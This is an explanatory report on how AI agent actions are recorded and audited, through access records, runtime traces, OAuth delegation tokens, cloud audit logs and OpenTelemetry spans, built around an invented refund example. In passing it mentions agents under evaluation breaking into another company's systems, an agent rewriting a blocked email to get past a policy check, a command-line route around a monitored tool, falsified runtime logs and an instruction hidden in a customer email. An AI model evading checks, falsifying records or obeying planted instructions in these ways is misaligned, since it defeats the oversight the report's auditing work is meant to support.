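# Recording what AI agents do: access records, execution records and provider-side logs

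## What an agent action is and who records it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on other systems. The model itself only produces text. The software, called the agent runtime, assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out any tool calls in that output. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function, command or outside service to run and gives the arguments for it.

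Many tool calls only read something, such as a web page or a customer's order history. Others are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent and are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. When one of these goes wrong, people who were not watching have to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether a rule was broken, and who or what was responsible. Any answers will be in records held by different parties.

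### The path of one action

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent for customer support. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for that use. An employee tells the agent to issue a 240-dollar refund for order 8841. The agent sends its first request to the shop's payment company at 10:02:14, and the request times out after 30 seconds. The agent retries at 10:02:45, receives the reply "succeeded", and tells the employee that it has made one refund.

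The employee types the request into a chat window or ticketing system, which can store the text, the account and the time. The runtime then combines the request with standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages, and sends all of it to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The model returns a tool call with the name of the refund function, the order number and the amount. The runtime and the model provider can each store both what was sent to the model and what it returned. A shop that runs a downloadable model on its own machines has no model provider at this step, so it has one fewer outside record.

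Before any money moves, some system has to decide whether the agent may make the call. It might be an authorisation server (which issues permissions as signed tokens), a gateway in front of the tool, or the payment company itself when it checks an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller). That system can record the caller's identity, the resource requested and the decision.

The runtime then sends the request to the payment company. It can record the arguments, the time and the result, which for the first call is only a timeout. The second attempt may come from the model, which receives the error and produces a new tool call, or from a retry rule in the runtime's code. If it comes from a retry rule, the model provider has no record of a separate decision to try again. The payment company is a service provider, an outside company whose system the agent calls. It can record each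 request it receives and what it did in response.

The outcome comes last. It is the change that took place in the system the agent acted on, which in this example is the money returned to the customer. The reply "succeeded" is a message about the outcome, and the agent's report is text the model produced after receiving that message. A timeout shows only that no reply arrived within 30 seconds, so it leaves unknown how many refunds the customer received.

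Researchers use several names for the runtime, including "harness" and "scaffolding". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that executes between model calls, including the code that shortens the conversation history when it grows too long. It also describes the harness as the place where audit evidence is produced or lost. The refund illustrates this, since the runtime is the only component that handles the request, the model's output, the tool call and the reply.

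Real paths are often longer than this one. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (an add-on that an agent can invoke, often from a third party) to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval in between. The delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which authority to act passes. Each added party sees only its own part of the path, and Nian and colleagues conclude that in such deployments there may be no single party that holds the complete trace.

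### Three kinds of record

The records along this path fall into three kinds, according to the question that each one answers.

| Kind of record | Question it answers | Usual writer | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access record | Who was allowed to reach what? | Authorisation server, gateway or identity system | Whether the agent's identity had permission to use the refund tool |
| Execution record | What did the agent's software run? | Agent runtime | Two refund calls, with their arguments, a timeout and a reply |
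| Provider-side log | What did an outside company receive, produce or do? | Model provider or service provider | The model's inputs and outputs; the refund requests that arrived and their processing |

A transcript is the ordered text of one run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. It normally also comes from the runtime and belongs with the execution records.

"Provider" can mean the model provider or a service provider such as the payment company, and their logs have little in common. The model provider's log may contain the whole conversation about order 8841, including the tool calls, but it shows what the payment company did only through the reply that the runtime passed back to the model. The payment company's log may contain every refund on the order but nothing about what the employee asked for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues,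 2024) draws a similar distinction. Its term "deployer" is broader than "model provider" and covers any company that runs an agent or its underlying model and serves it to users. A deployer can in principle see all of the system's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them, while a service provider sees only what concerns its own service. The deployer's logs are therefore better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the service provider's logs are better for understanding the effects of the tool itself.

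Access and execution are just as easy to confuse. An agent with permission to use the refund tool may have issued no refunds, one or fifty. Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* about configuration files, which can show what an agent could do but never what it did.

Zhao and colleagues also offer the closest published parallel to the three kinds of record, in an invented teaching example. A firm's agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's own log records the permission under which it acted. The authorisation server's log shows that a signed-in employee approved that permission four seconds before delivery, for the same recipient and the same file. The mail gateway's log shows the delivery, with a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway computed independently and that matches the other two logs. The conclusion that the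 email complied with the firm's policy therefore rests on logs from three systems. The parallel with the refund is not exact, because the mail gateway belongs to the firm's own IT department, whereas the payment company is an outsider, whose log is harder for the shop to alter and to obtain.

An investigator with only one of the three quickly gets stuck. *An AI agent audit log for production access* (Dodds, 2026) describes a Monday morning on which a customer reports that somebody voided a batch of invoices over the weekend. If the team's agents all call the billing service directly with an API key, the service's log contains the key but not the agent, the person it was acting for or the conversation that led to the call. Dodds is writing on the blog of a product that addresses this problem, but the observation does not depend on the product.

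Even a complete set of records is not enough if nobody can match them. The tianpan.co blog post *The Audit Trail Mismatch* follows the request "send the Q2 report to my CFO" through the logs of a chat window, a runtime, a tool and an email company. Each system uses its own identifiers in its log and doesn't pass them on, so engineers have to match entries by user and approximate time, which sometimes pairs the wrong entries without any warning. The usual fix is a correlation identifier, a value that stays with the task through every step so that records from different parties can be matched. Records linked in this way, from the person's request through authorisation and execution to the outcome, form an audit chain.

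The same post separates what the user asked for, what the agent decided to do and what the tool executed. For order 8841, the employee asked for one refund of 240 dollars, and the agent made two calls for it. What the payment company executed is unknown, but someone reading the agent's report of "one refund" would not know there was anything to check.

### From visibility to evidence

In 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues worried that an agent could take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person noticed, and that some harms would surface only much later. They wanted visibility, by which they meant information about who uses agents, where, why and how. The three measures they examined were activity logs, identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent, and real-time monitoring. They did not push for immediate adoption, partly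 because detailed information about what an agent does for someone can reveal a lot about that person.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Existing collections of AI incidents draw largely on public information, which leaves out details such as an agent's browser history or the reasoning text that the model writes before acting. Logs alone would miss causes outside the model. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent fails to correct a bug because a fault in the runtime kept it from receiving all the error messages.

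An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that security teams often cannot prove what an agent did, though they can say what it is allowed to do. It cites several incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Much of what a runtime stores is debugging telemetry, data that helps developers find out why a program is slow or fails. Audit evidence can require different fields, even for the same event. A developer looking into the 10:02:14 timeout wants the error code, the delay and the software version. An auditor looking into the refund wants to know which employee asked, what permission was in force, what exact arguments both calls used, and what the payment company has on file. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly sorts traces by their level of detail. A trace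 of the whole run supports a coarse audit, a step-by-step trace supports debugging, and a trace with each tool call's parameters supports enforcing safety rules.

Records of agent actions often lack the fields an auditor needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent traces through an automatic rule checker. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For rules that depend on what came before an action, such as "no refund without prior approval", the checker could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

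*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines audit as "the structured emission of evidence for adjudication" and does not count an ordinary log with a compliance tag as audit. The architecture requires one record per decision, always with the same fields. The components that enforce the decision add to the record whether it took effect. The records must also be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes, though nothing prevents them.

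However, a tamper-evident record can still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a runtime write false entries while it ran, and the cryptographic seal still verified. A seal shows only that a record hasn't changed since the runtime wrote it, not whether it was true to begin with. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the runtime is the only writer of the record, so outsiders have nothing independent to check it against. Language models made these judgements from the source code, but two models from different vendors agreed that none of the sixteen provides an independent check. On this view, a record becomes evidence when someone outside the runtime keeps a separate record of the same events.

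That seems right for disputes, and it suggests that the same file can be good evidence for one reader and poor evidence for another. The shop's engineers have little reason to doubt their own runtime's record of the two calls, but a customer who suspects the shop of keeping the money has good reason to ask for the payment company's record.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The shop can commission an audit of order 8841 at any time, but the auditor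 cannot recover the employee's request if nobody stored it, or the payment company's log if the company has deleted it.

The authors also distinguish auditability from observability, the traces and dashboards operators use to monitor a running system. If a dashboard shows prompts and tool names but omits approvals and the caller's identity, an operator can see that something happened but can't determine whether it was compliant or who was responsible. Their framework requires five conditions for a defensible audit, covering the actions, their context, the policy, responsibility and the integrity of the record.

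Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because they define auditability as whatever makes accountability possible. They also make the testable claim that most deployed systems lack auditability, but their evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes from tools they built themselves and from open-source projects. They acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system, and that commercial products may have internal records that don't appear in public code.

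Another objection is that auditability may do little to achieve accountability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that more observability can look like a solution even when nobody gains the authority to intervene or obtain repair. An exhaustive trace may be unintelligible to the user, unavailable to the third party who was harmed, or unconnected to any body that could order a remedy. The paper therefore reserves "accountability evidence" for material used in a procedure that can question the action and change its consequences, and it leaves the forum using the material to judge how much is enough. This notion of accountability is wider than that of Nian and colleagues, who require only a verdict on compliance and responsibility. Complete records of order 8841 would support such a verdict but would do little for a customer who cannot see them and has nobody to take them to.

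## What access records show

Several systems can record that the shop's agent had permission to refund order 8841, some of them a long way from the refund itself.

### Where access records arise

The earliest record usually comes from the identity system that issues the agent's token. It can show who asked for the token, on whose behalf, and with what rights. Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services, lists further events of this kind in *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*. They include a user's first connection of an outside account, each renewal of the token, and any change in the agent's rights. For sensitive actions, the identity system can also send a prompt to the user's phone and issue the token only if the user accepts. The log then shows whether the user approved the request, refused it or let it expire, so it is one of the few access records that contain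 a human decision.

Many companies keep API keys and tokens in a secret store, which releases them to programs on request. The store's log shows, for example, that an agent fetched the key for a payment company at a certain time. Auth0, which sells such a store, argues that a company can no longer see this access in one place if each team keeps tokens in its own database.

A tool gateway sits between the runtime and the tools and checks each call before passing it on. Finally, the system the agent acts on, here the payment company, checks the credential at its own entry point.

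The number of entries can differ a lot between these systems. A token that lasts an hour can cover any number of calls, so the identity system may have one entry for the token while the gateway has fifty for the calls. An investigator counting refund attempts needs the log from the gateway or the payment company.

### One record, field by field

CloudTrail is the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. It records requests to AWS's own services, such as file storage, whether they come from a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. The table lists the fields that matter most for an audit, taken from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* and *CloudTrail userIdentity element*.

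| What an auditor looks for | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `userIdentity` | The type of identity that made the request and the credentials it used |
| Session | `sessionContext`, within `userIdentity` | When AWS issued the temporary credentials, and whether the user also logged in with a second device |
| Operation | `eventSource`, `eventName` | The service and the requested action |
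| Resource | `resources`, `requestParameters` | The items involved and the parameters of the request |
| Time | `eventTime` | When the service completed the request, by the service's own clock |
| Origin | `sourceIPAddress`, `userAgent` | The network address and the program that sent the request |
| Allowed or denied | `errorCode`, `errorMessage` | The error, if there was one, including authorisation failures |
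| Reply | `responseElements` | The service's response to an action that makes a change |

AWS gives a sample record in which a user named Mary_Major turns on logging for a trail (a configured stream of log entries) called myTrail. Her session began at 21:11:57 without multi-factor authentication, and the service completed her request at 21:33:41. The record shows who did what, to which resource and when, but it has no field for why she did it.

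Some fields are easy to misread. `userAgent` identifies the client software, such as AWS's command-line tool, rather than an AI agent. An AI agent that runs this tool can look the same in that field as an employee who types the command by hand. No field records that a request was allowed, so an auditor infers permission from the absence of an error. This takes some care because, according to AWS, certain services put their error information in `responseElements` instead of the usual error fields.

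Programs often work under a role, a set of permissions that users and programs can take on for a limited time. The identity field then shows the role and a session name supplied by the caller, instead of a user such as Mary_Major. To trace the request to the original user, an auditor needs another field, `sourceIdentity`, which AWS says is collected only if an administrator sets that up. A company that uses AWS's central login service can get the user's ID from the `onBehalfOf` field.

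Another field, `invokedByDelegate`, comes closer to what an auditor of agents needs. It appears when an outside company uses temporary delegated access to act in a customer's account, and it records that company's account number. In AWS's example, the company makes the request with a role named Alice, and the auditor can see both the role and the company. But a company may run several agents, and the account number doesn't identify which one made the request.

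### Naming both the person and the agent

A more general way to record both parties is to identify them in the token an application uses to gain access. Most web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize an application to act for them without handing over a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an extension that lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can identify both a person and whoever is acting for them.

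For the refund, the exchange could go as follows. The runtime sends the authorisation server a token that represents the employee and a second token that represents the agent. The server validates both, applies its policy and issues a new token for the refund tool. Decoded, its main contents might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
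}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, the person whose rights the agent is using, and `scope` is the extent of those rights. The `act` entry, called the actor claim, identifies the party using them. If the support agent passed the task to a second agent, the server could issue another token with the second agent in `act` and the support agent nested inside that entry. A reader could then trace the delegation from the current actor back to the first.

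Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the employee, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Delegation is possible only if the request includes the agent's own token, which is optional. Even when the runtime sends both tokens, the authorisation server may issue a new one that does not identify both parties.

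The nested entries are also weak evidence. Under the standard, receiving systems should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information, so a service doesn't need to check the earlier actors before allowing a request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that the server issuing the current token may not have authenticated the earlier actors itself and may have copied them from the previous token. An auditor who relies on the nested entries is trusting each server to have copied them correctly.

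The proposed profile would make these claims uniform across token types. Many systems today infer the actor from the client registration, the entry created when a developer registers an application with the authorisation server. McGuinness points out that this fails when several agents share one registration, or when a request passes through intermediaries or into another organisation. The profile therefore keeps the person, the actor and the registration separate. It also attaches a namespace to the actor's name, so that one company's "support-agent" can't be mistaken for another's, and recommends a label for the type of actor, such as "ai_agent".

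None of this is settled yet. McGuinness's document is an individual draft that expires on 1 November 2026 unless someone renews it. An earlier draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have put the agent's identity into the authorisation request, so that the user approved a particular agent. It expired in February 2026. In July another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), proposed combining several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. The actor claim has always been in the standard, so a shop can use it now within its own systems, but there is no agreed form that an outside payment company would also understand.

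The actor claim in a token helps an auditor only if the receiving system copies both names into its own log. The name "support-agent" identifies a piece of software that may be running in forty conversations at once, so the log can't show which run acted unless each run has its own session or token.

### Shared and borrowed credentials

Many agents have no identity of their own. If all of a shop's agents use one API key, the payment company's log shows that the shop made a request but not which agent made it, as in Dodds's example of the voided invoices. A shared credential was also involved in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. It is hard to work out later which agent made a request. Investigators can compare request times with other logs, but they may be unable to distinguish two agents that were active in the same minute.

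When an agent uses a user's token, the access record identifies the user but not the agent, whereas a record made with a shared key identifies neither. In Auth0's example, a user asks an agent to summarise sales data, and the agent fetches the data from Salesforce, a customer-records service, with a token stored under the user's identity. The log can then look as if the user opened the records.

The borrowed token may be worse for attribution than a shared key in one respect. A log entry with a shared key clearly doesn't identify who acted, so an investigator knows to look further. But an entry with an employee's name looks complete, and the employee may have to explain an action they never took. Conversely, an employee who did export the customer list can claim that the agent did it.

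Other fields sometimes help distinguish the agent from the employee. Their network addresses will normally differ if the agent runs on a server and the employee works from a laptop, but not if a coding agent runs on the employee's own machine. Auth0 recommends keeping users' tokens in its store, which records each retrieval, but concedes that this does not fully solve the problem. Someone still has to connect the agent's retrieval of the token at 10:02 to what happened in Salesforce a few seconds later.

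### What clouds leave off by default

All of this assumes that the system writes a record. By default, the large cloud companies log changes to a system's set-up but mostly don't log operations on the data inside it.

By default, AWS's CloudTrail log records management events, such as the creation of a storage bucket (a container for files), but not data events, such as reading, writing or deleting a file in the bucket. Customers have to switch on logging of data events and pay extra for it, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains. Data events also include operations on database items and on several services made for agents, including AWS's tool gateway, token store and agent identity service. A company could therefore run its agents through all three services and, with the default settings, have no CloudTrail entries for the individual operations. AWS's *Log data events for S3 buckets with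 sensitive data* advises customers to log data events wherever they store sensitive or business-critical files.

Google's cloud is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers can't turn off the log of administrative changes, but the Data Access log is off by default for every service except BigQuery, a database for large-scale analysis. Despite its name, the Data Access log also covers the creation and modification of users' data. It is also off by default on Google Cloud's servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

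By default, Google logs requests that its security policies block, so an investigator may find a blocked request but no record of the reads that succeeded. When a read fails for lack of permission, Google Cloud may remove the caller's email address from the record, unless the caller is a service account (an identity for software). An agent with its own service account therefore stays identifiable, but one that uses an employee's identity might not.

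Google attributes its default to the volume of data, and AWS also says data events are often high in volume. The volume is a real problem, and agents probably add to it, because an agent may open dozens of files to answer one question. But the missing events are the ones that matter when an agent discloses something it should not have. A company cannot recover them after an incident, because switching the logs on captures only later events.

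Even with every log enabled, a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. AWS uses an `addendum` field for entries that arrived late or needed correction. One listed reason is an outage in the service that should have reported the event, which AWS calls exceptionally rare. In 2025, a defect in a workplace AI assistant left some file accesses out of the audit log.

### What the refund's access records prove

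Suppose that the shop has done everything right. Its gateway logs every call, and its tokens identify both the employee and the agent. The access records for order 8841 might then read:

```
10:02:14  person=employee-17  agent=support-agent  session=5502
          operation=create-refund  resource=order-8841  decision=allowed
10:02:45  person=employee-17  agent=support-agent  session=5502
          operation=create-refund  resource=order-8841  decision=allowed
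```

The main strength of access records is that the agent does not write them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that tools and services should record each request as they observe it at their boundary, "not as reported by the Agent". If the agent reports one refund but the gateway recorded two calls, the gateway's count is still two. False entries in the runtime's own record, such as those in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, would not change that count either.

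The value of this independence depends on the set-up. A gateway that runs inside the runtime adds little, since whoever can tamper with the runtime can probably tamper with the gateway too. Permissions also matter, because an agent with an administrator's credentials could delete an AWS trail, which AWS mentions as an ordinary operation. A gateway that the shop operates is independent of the agent but not of the shop, which matters in a dispute with a customer.

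The lines also leave out most of what happened. "Allowed" means the gateway let the call through. It doesn't show that the payment company received the call, and an entry from the identity system would show even less.

Access records leave out more when an action reads data. CloudTrail leaves the reply field empty for read-only operations, so an entry for a download identifies the file but not its contents. If someone has edited the file since, an auditor needs the earlier version to know what the agent saw. A search record may include the terms but not the results, which went into the model's input and may have influenced its next step.

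Access records contain more detail about write operations, but that detail is limited. In its standard configuration, CloudTrail omits the request parameters when they exceed 100 kilobytes, so the record of a very large request can contain less detail than the record of a small one. The refund lines above don't include the amount, and a gateway that checks only whether the agent may use the refund tool doesn't need to store it. An agent that refunded 2,400 dollars instead of 240 would have produced the same two lines.

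Access records also omit the reason for the action. Kuehlewind and Birkholz observe that conventional logs typically contain an event such as "payment executed" without a clear link to the user's intent, the approvals or the steps of delegation. The gateway's lines do identify the employee, but they don't show whether employee-17 asked for one refund or two, or whether the model or a retry rule triggered the second call.

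## What execution records show

The runtime's own record may show the amount of each refund for order 8841 and whether the model or a retry rule triggered the second call, neither of which the gateway's log lines show.

### A run as a tree of timed steps

Many runtimes record a run with a method that engineers developed for web services. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start time, end time and some labelled fields. Each span has an identifier and stores the identifier of the span it ran inside. All the spans of one request form a trace, which software can draw as a tree.

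Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, explains why execution records need this much detail. In its example, an ordinary monitoring tool reports that a chat request succeeded in 4.2 seconds, during which the agent made five model calls. In the third call, the model chose the wrong tool. The tool returned outdated information, which the model summarised accurately. No step produced an error, so only someone who reads the steps can find the mistake.

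OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for these steps so that different tools can read the same trace. The main ones are in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Step | Operation name | Typical fields | Only if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
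| Model | `chat` | Model and provider; error type | Instructions, messages sent and returned |
| Tool | `execute_tool` | Tool name; call identifier; error type | Arguments, result |

With shortened field names, the refund might leave this trace:

```
invoke_agent support-agent      10:02:11   37 s   conversation=5502
  chat example-model            10:02:11    3 s
  execute_tool create_refund    10:02:14   30 s   call=A1   error=timeout
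  chat example-model            10:02:44    1 s
  execute_tool create_refund    10:02:45    1 s   call=B2
  chat example-model            10:02:46    2 s
```

The call identifier links a tool call in the model's output to the result the runtime later passes back. Here the second refund has a new identifier and follows a model step, so the model issued it after receiving the timeout. A retry rule in the runtime's code would have repeated the request without the model step at 10:02:44.

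The trace answers one of the two questions. The amount is still missing.

### Content that is off by default

Under the conventions, a recorder captures the arguments and result of a tool call only if the deployer switches this on. The same applies to the model's instructions and messages. OpenTelemetry gives the reasons as the size and sensitivity of the text, the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to let different people see operational data and user data. With capture on, the two refund steps become more useful:

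```
  execute_tool create_refund    10:02:14   30 s   call=A1   error=timeout
      arguments: order=8841  amount=240  currency=USD
  execute_tool create_refund    10:02:45    1 s   call=B2
      arguments: order=8841  amount=240  currency=USD
      result: status=succeeded
```

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 dollars. With the default trace, an auditor can't tell whether the rule applied to order 8841. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. They prove that if none of the relevant steps contains a field the rule depends on, the rule stays undecidable however many events the system logs, though they call this "not a deep result". They also measure separately whether an action appears in the record and whether enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it. The default trace does well on the first measure, since it includes both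 refunds, and badly on the second.

For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends that deployers keep the content in separate storage, with its own access controls, and put a reference to it on the span. The project plans to define a common format for these references but has not yet done so, so an auditor may have to learn a different arrangement for each product.

Captured text can also differ from what the model received. Recorders may shorten or filter messages, and a deployer can install code that modifies them before they are stored. This is a sensible way to remove card numbers, but an auditor who finds a message without one can't tell from the message alone whether the customer sent one. Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to measure average delays, but the shop loses evidence about a disputed refund if the sample doesn't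 include its trace.

The conventions are unfinished, and their fields change between versions. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, is now only a notice. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) adds that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A later version of OpenTelemetry's agent page adds a step for workflows and no longer lists the model's response identifier among the fields for a remote agent, so a search that relies on this field could return nothing. Recorders built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format by default. Two agents in the same company can therefore follow the conventions and still produce different records.

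Companies are adopting the format anyway. Anthropic, for example, has begun a public beta that exports traces in this format from its model interface, hosted agents and developer kits, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

### Where the recorder sits

The traces above come from code inside the agent's process. A deployer can also record tool calls at a gateway or activity in the operating system.

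| Recording point | Captures | Misses | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls, and how the steps nest | Tools without a recorder; what a script does once it starts | Both calls, the timeout and the model step between them |
| Gateway in front of the tool | Each call that passes through, and the decision on it | Most of the conversation; calls that take another route | Both calls, with the amount if the gateway stores arguments |
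| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of each event; the content of encrypted traffic | Traffic to the payment company shortly after 10:02 |

A recorder inside the process has the most context, but someone has to build it for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work of finding places in the framework's code where a recorder can attach, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result, and repairing it when the framework changes. This takes so much engineering time that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Developers may still have to add recording by hand for tools that their own application runs directly. Because the recorder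 shares a process with the runtime, whoever controls the runtime can falsify the record, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated.

A gateway avoids that last problem if it runs elsewhere. It can store the exact arguments of a call, which matters when the runtime's trace leaves them out. But it doesn't receive the conversation that led to the call, and it doesn't record actions that bypass it. For example, an agent with access to a command line and the payment company's API key could issue a refund without using the refund tool.

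The operating system is harder to bypass, because a program needs it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Each such request is a system call. Two common ways to log system calls on Linux are auditd, its standard audit service, and eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. Recording at this level is most useful when a tool call triggers further actions. If an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes 300 files, the runtime may record only one tool call and the script's name, whereas the operating system can record each deletion.

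The operating system can't supply the meaning of these events. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that auditd and eBPF tracing can't attribute actions to anything at the level of the agent's task. Zhang doesn't test this, but it could happen if one process runs forty customer conversations. All the connections to the payment company would come from that process, and encryption would hide the order numbers. The eBPF recorder that OpenTelemetry (2026) brought to version 1.0 collects traces from Linux programs without changes to their source code. It starts with request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services, which are useful for running a system but do little to explain why an agent deleted a file.

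*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this gap. It uses eBPF to read the agent's traffic with the model where it is not encrypted, and to record system events such as new processes and opened files. It matches the two streams so an investigator can see which model output came before which deletion. Part of the matching relies on a second language model, so an auditor should rely on the recorded events and treat the links between them as inferences.

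### What recording at the gateway costs

A gateway delays every tool call that passes through it. Nian and colleagues measured this delay in Aegis, a program that checks each call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds, so about ten of the calls were delayed longer. Nian and colleagues estimate that a model call takes 1 to 30 seconds, so a delay of 23.1 milliseconds is about 2 per cent of the fastest model call.

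The measurement covers the whole check, including a network round trip, a scan for signs of risk and the evaluation of the deployer's rules. It doesn't separate the time spent recording from the time spent checking, and it excludes the time that a held call spends waiting for a person. Because the calls were made one after another, it also doesn't show how Aegis performs when hundreds of agents use it at once. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent.

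These figures are probably not independent. Nian and colleagues credit Aegis to a paper by Yuan and colleagues, and Aojie Yuan is also a joint first author on *Auditable Agents*. Zhang reports a median of under 1.3 milliseconds for PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a user's own machine, but Zhang also built PunkGo. The set-ups differ too much to compare the two medians with each other. But both are far shorter than the time a model takes to respond, so speed would be a good reason not to record only if an independent test found a delay many times longer. Storage, privacy and engineering time are more plausible reasons.

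### Missing retries, approvals and hand-offs

According to Nian and colleagues, traces often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents, or represent them poorly. The researchers rely on other papers and published descriptions of tools, so it is unclear how common the problem is in deployed products.

Retries can disappear because of where a span starts and ends. Suppose that the shop's refund function contains a retry rule and that the recorder wraps the whole function. The first attempt times out, the function waits a second and tries again, and the trace contains a single line:

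```
  execute_tool create_refund    10:02:14   32 s   call=A1
```

The execution record shows no error because the conventions require an error type only when an operation ends in an error, and this one succeeded. An auditor reading the record would count one refund call, but the gateway's log has two. The only hint of the other call is that the refund took 32 seconds. Similarly, the gateway can't count retries that the tool makes after receiving a call.

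A fallback, in which the runtime switches to a second model or tool after the first one fails, can be missing from the record in the same way. Approvals can be missing because a manager may approve a refund in a chat window or ticketing system that the runtime's recorder doesn't cover. OpenTelemetry defines operation names for model calls, tool runs, agent runs and document searches, among others, but none for approvals, retries or fallbacks. Developers can add their own names, but software that reads traces from several frameworks won't be able to interpret them.

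In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves it. If the trace contains only the sent email, an auditor can't distinguish a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy. A missing approval record also doesn't prove that nobody approved it. The paper suggests that runtimes may need to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly, but leaves the question open. A gateway can help. Aegis, for example, records allowed, blocked, held and approved calls as separate events, though it identifies only the immediate caller and the session, not the full delegation chain.

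Recording a hand-off clearly depends on both agents following the same conventions. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, advises that the delegating agent should write the `invoke_agent` span and the second agent should record its own steps under its own name. If a developer forgets to set the name, Honeycomb's timeline labels the steps "Unknown". In Sentry's sample trace, the hand-off is a tool call named "transfer_to_writer", with the second agent's run nested inside it. Sentry also uses `gen_ai.request` for the step that OpenTelemetry calls `chat`, so a search written for one company's traces may not work on another's. When the second agent belongs to an outside company, the first company's trace may contain only one long step, with no details of what happened inside it.

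Some of this information may be recoverable even without logs. Nian and colleagues developed a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In their tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. The alternatives reached at most about 4 per cent, but the method's accuracy is still far too low to settle who was responsible for a payment. The method also has to be in place while the model is generating text, so a shop that rents its model from an outside provider probably can't add it alone. It recovers the order in which the agents' contributions appear in the final text, but not how the agents communicated.

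### Which input caused which step

Suppose a support agent reads a customer's order history, the shop's returns policy and an email from the customer, and then issues a refund that no employee requested. A complete trace would show all four steps in order, but an auditor still couldn't tell whether the agent was applying the policy or obeying an instruction hidden in the email. As Nian and colleagues put it, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the dependencies.

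The problem arises because a runtime normally sends the model the conversation so far at each step, so any part of it could have caused the next tool call. If the shop has stored the exact input, an investigator can rule out some direct causes. An email that the runtime had already cut from the conversation could have influenced the refund only indirectly, for example through a summary or an earlier decision. But the stored input doesn't show which of the remaining texts caused the refund.

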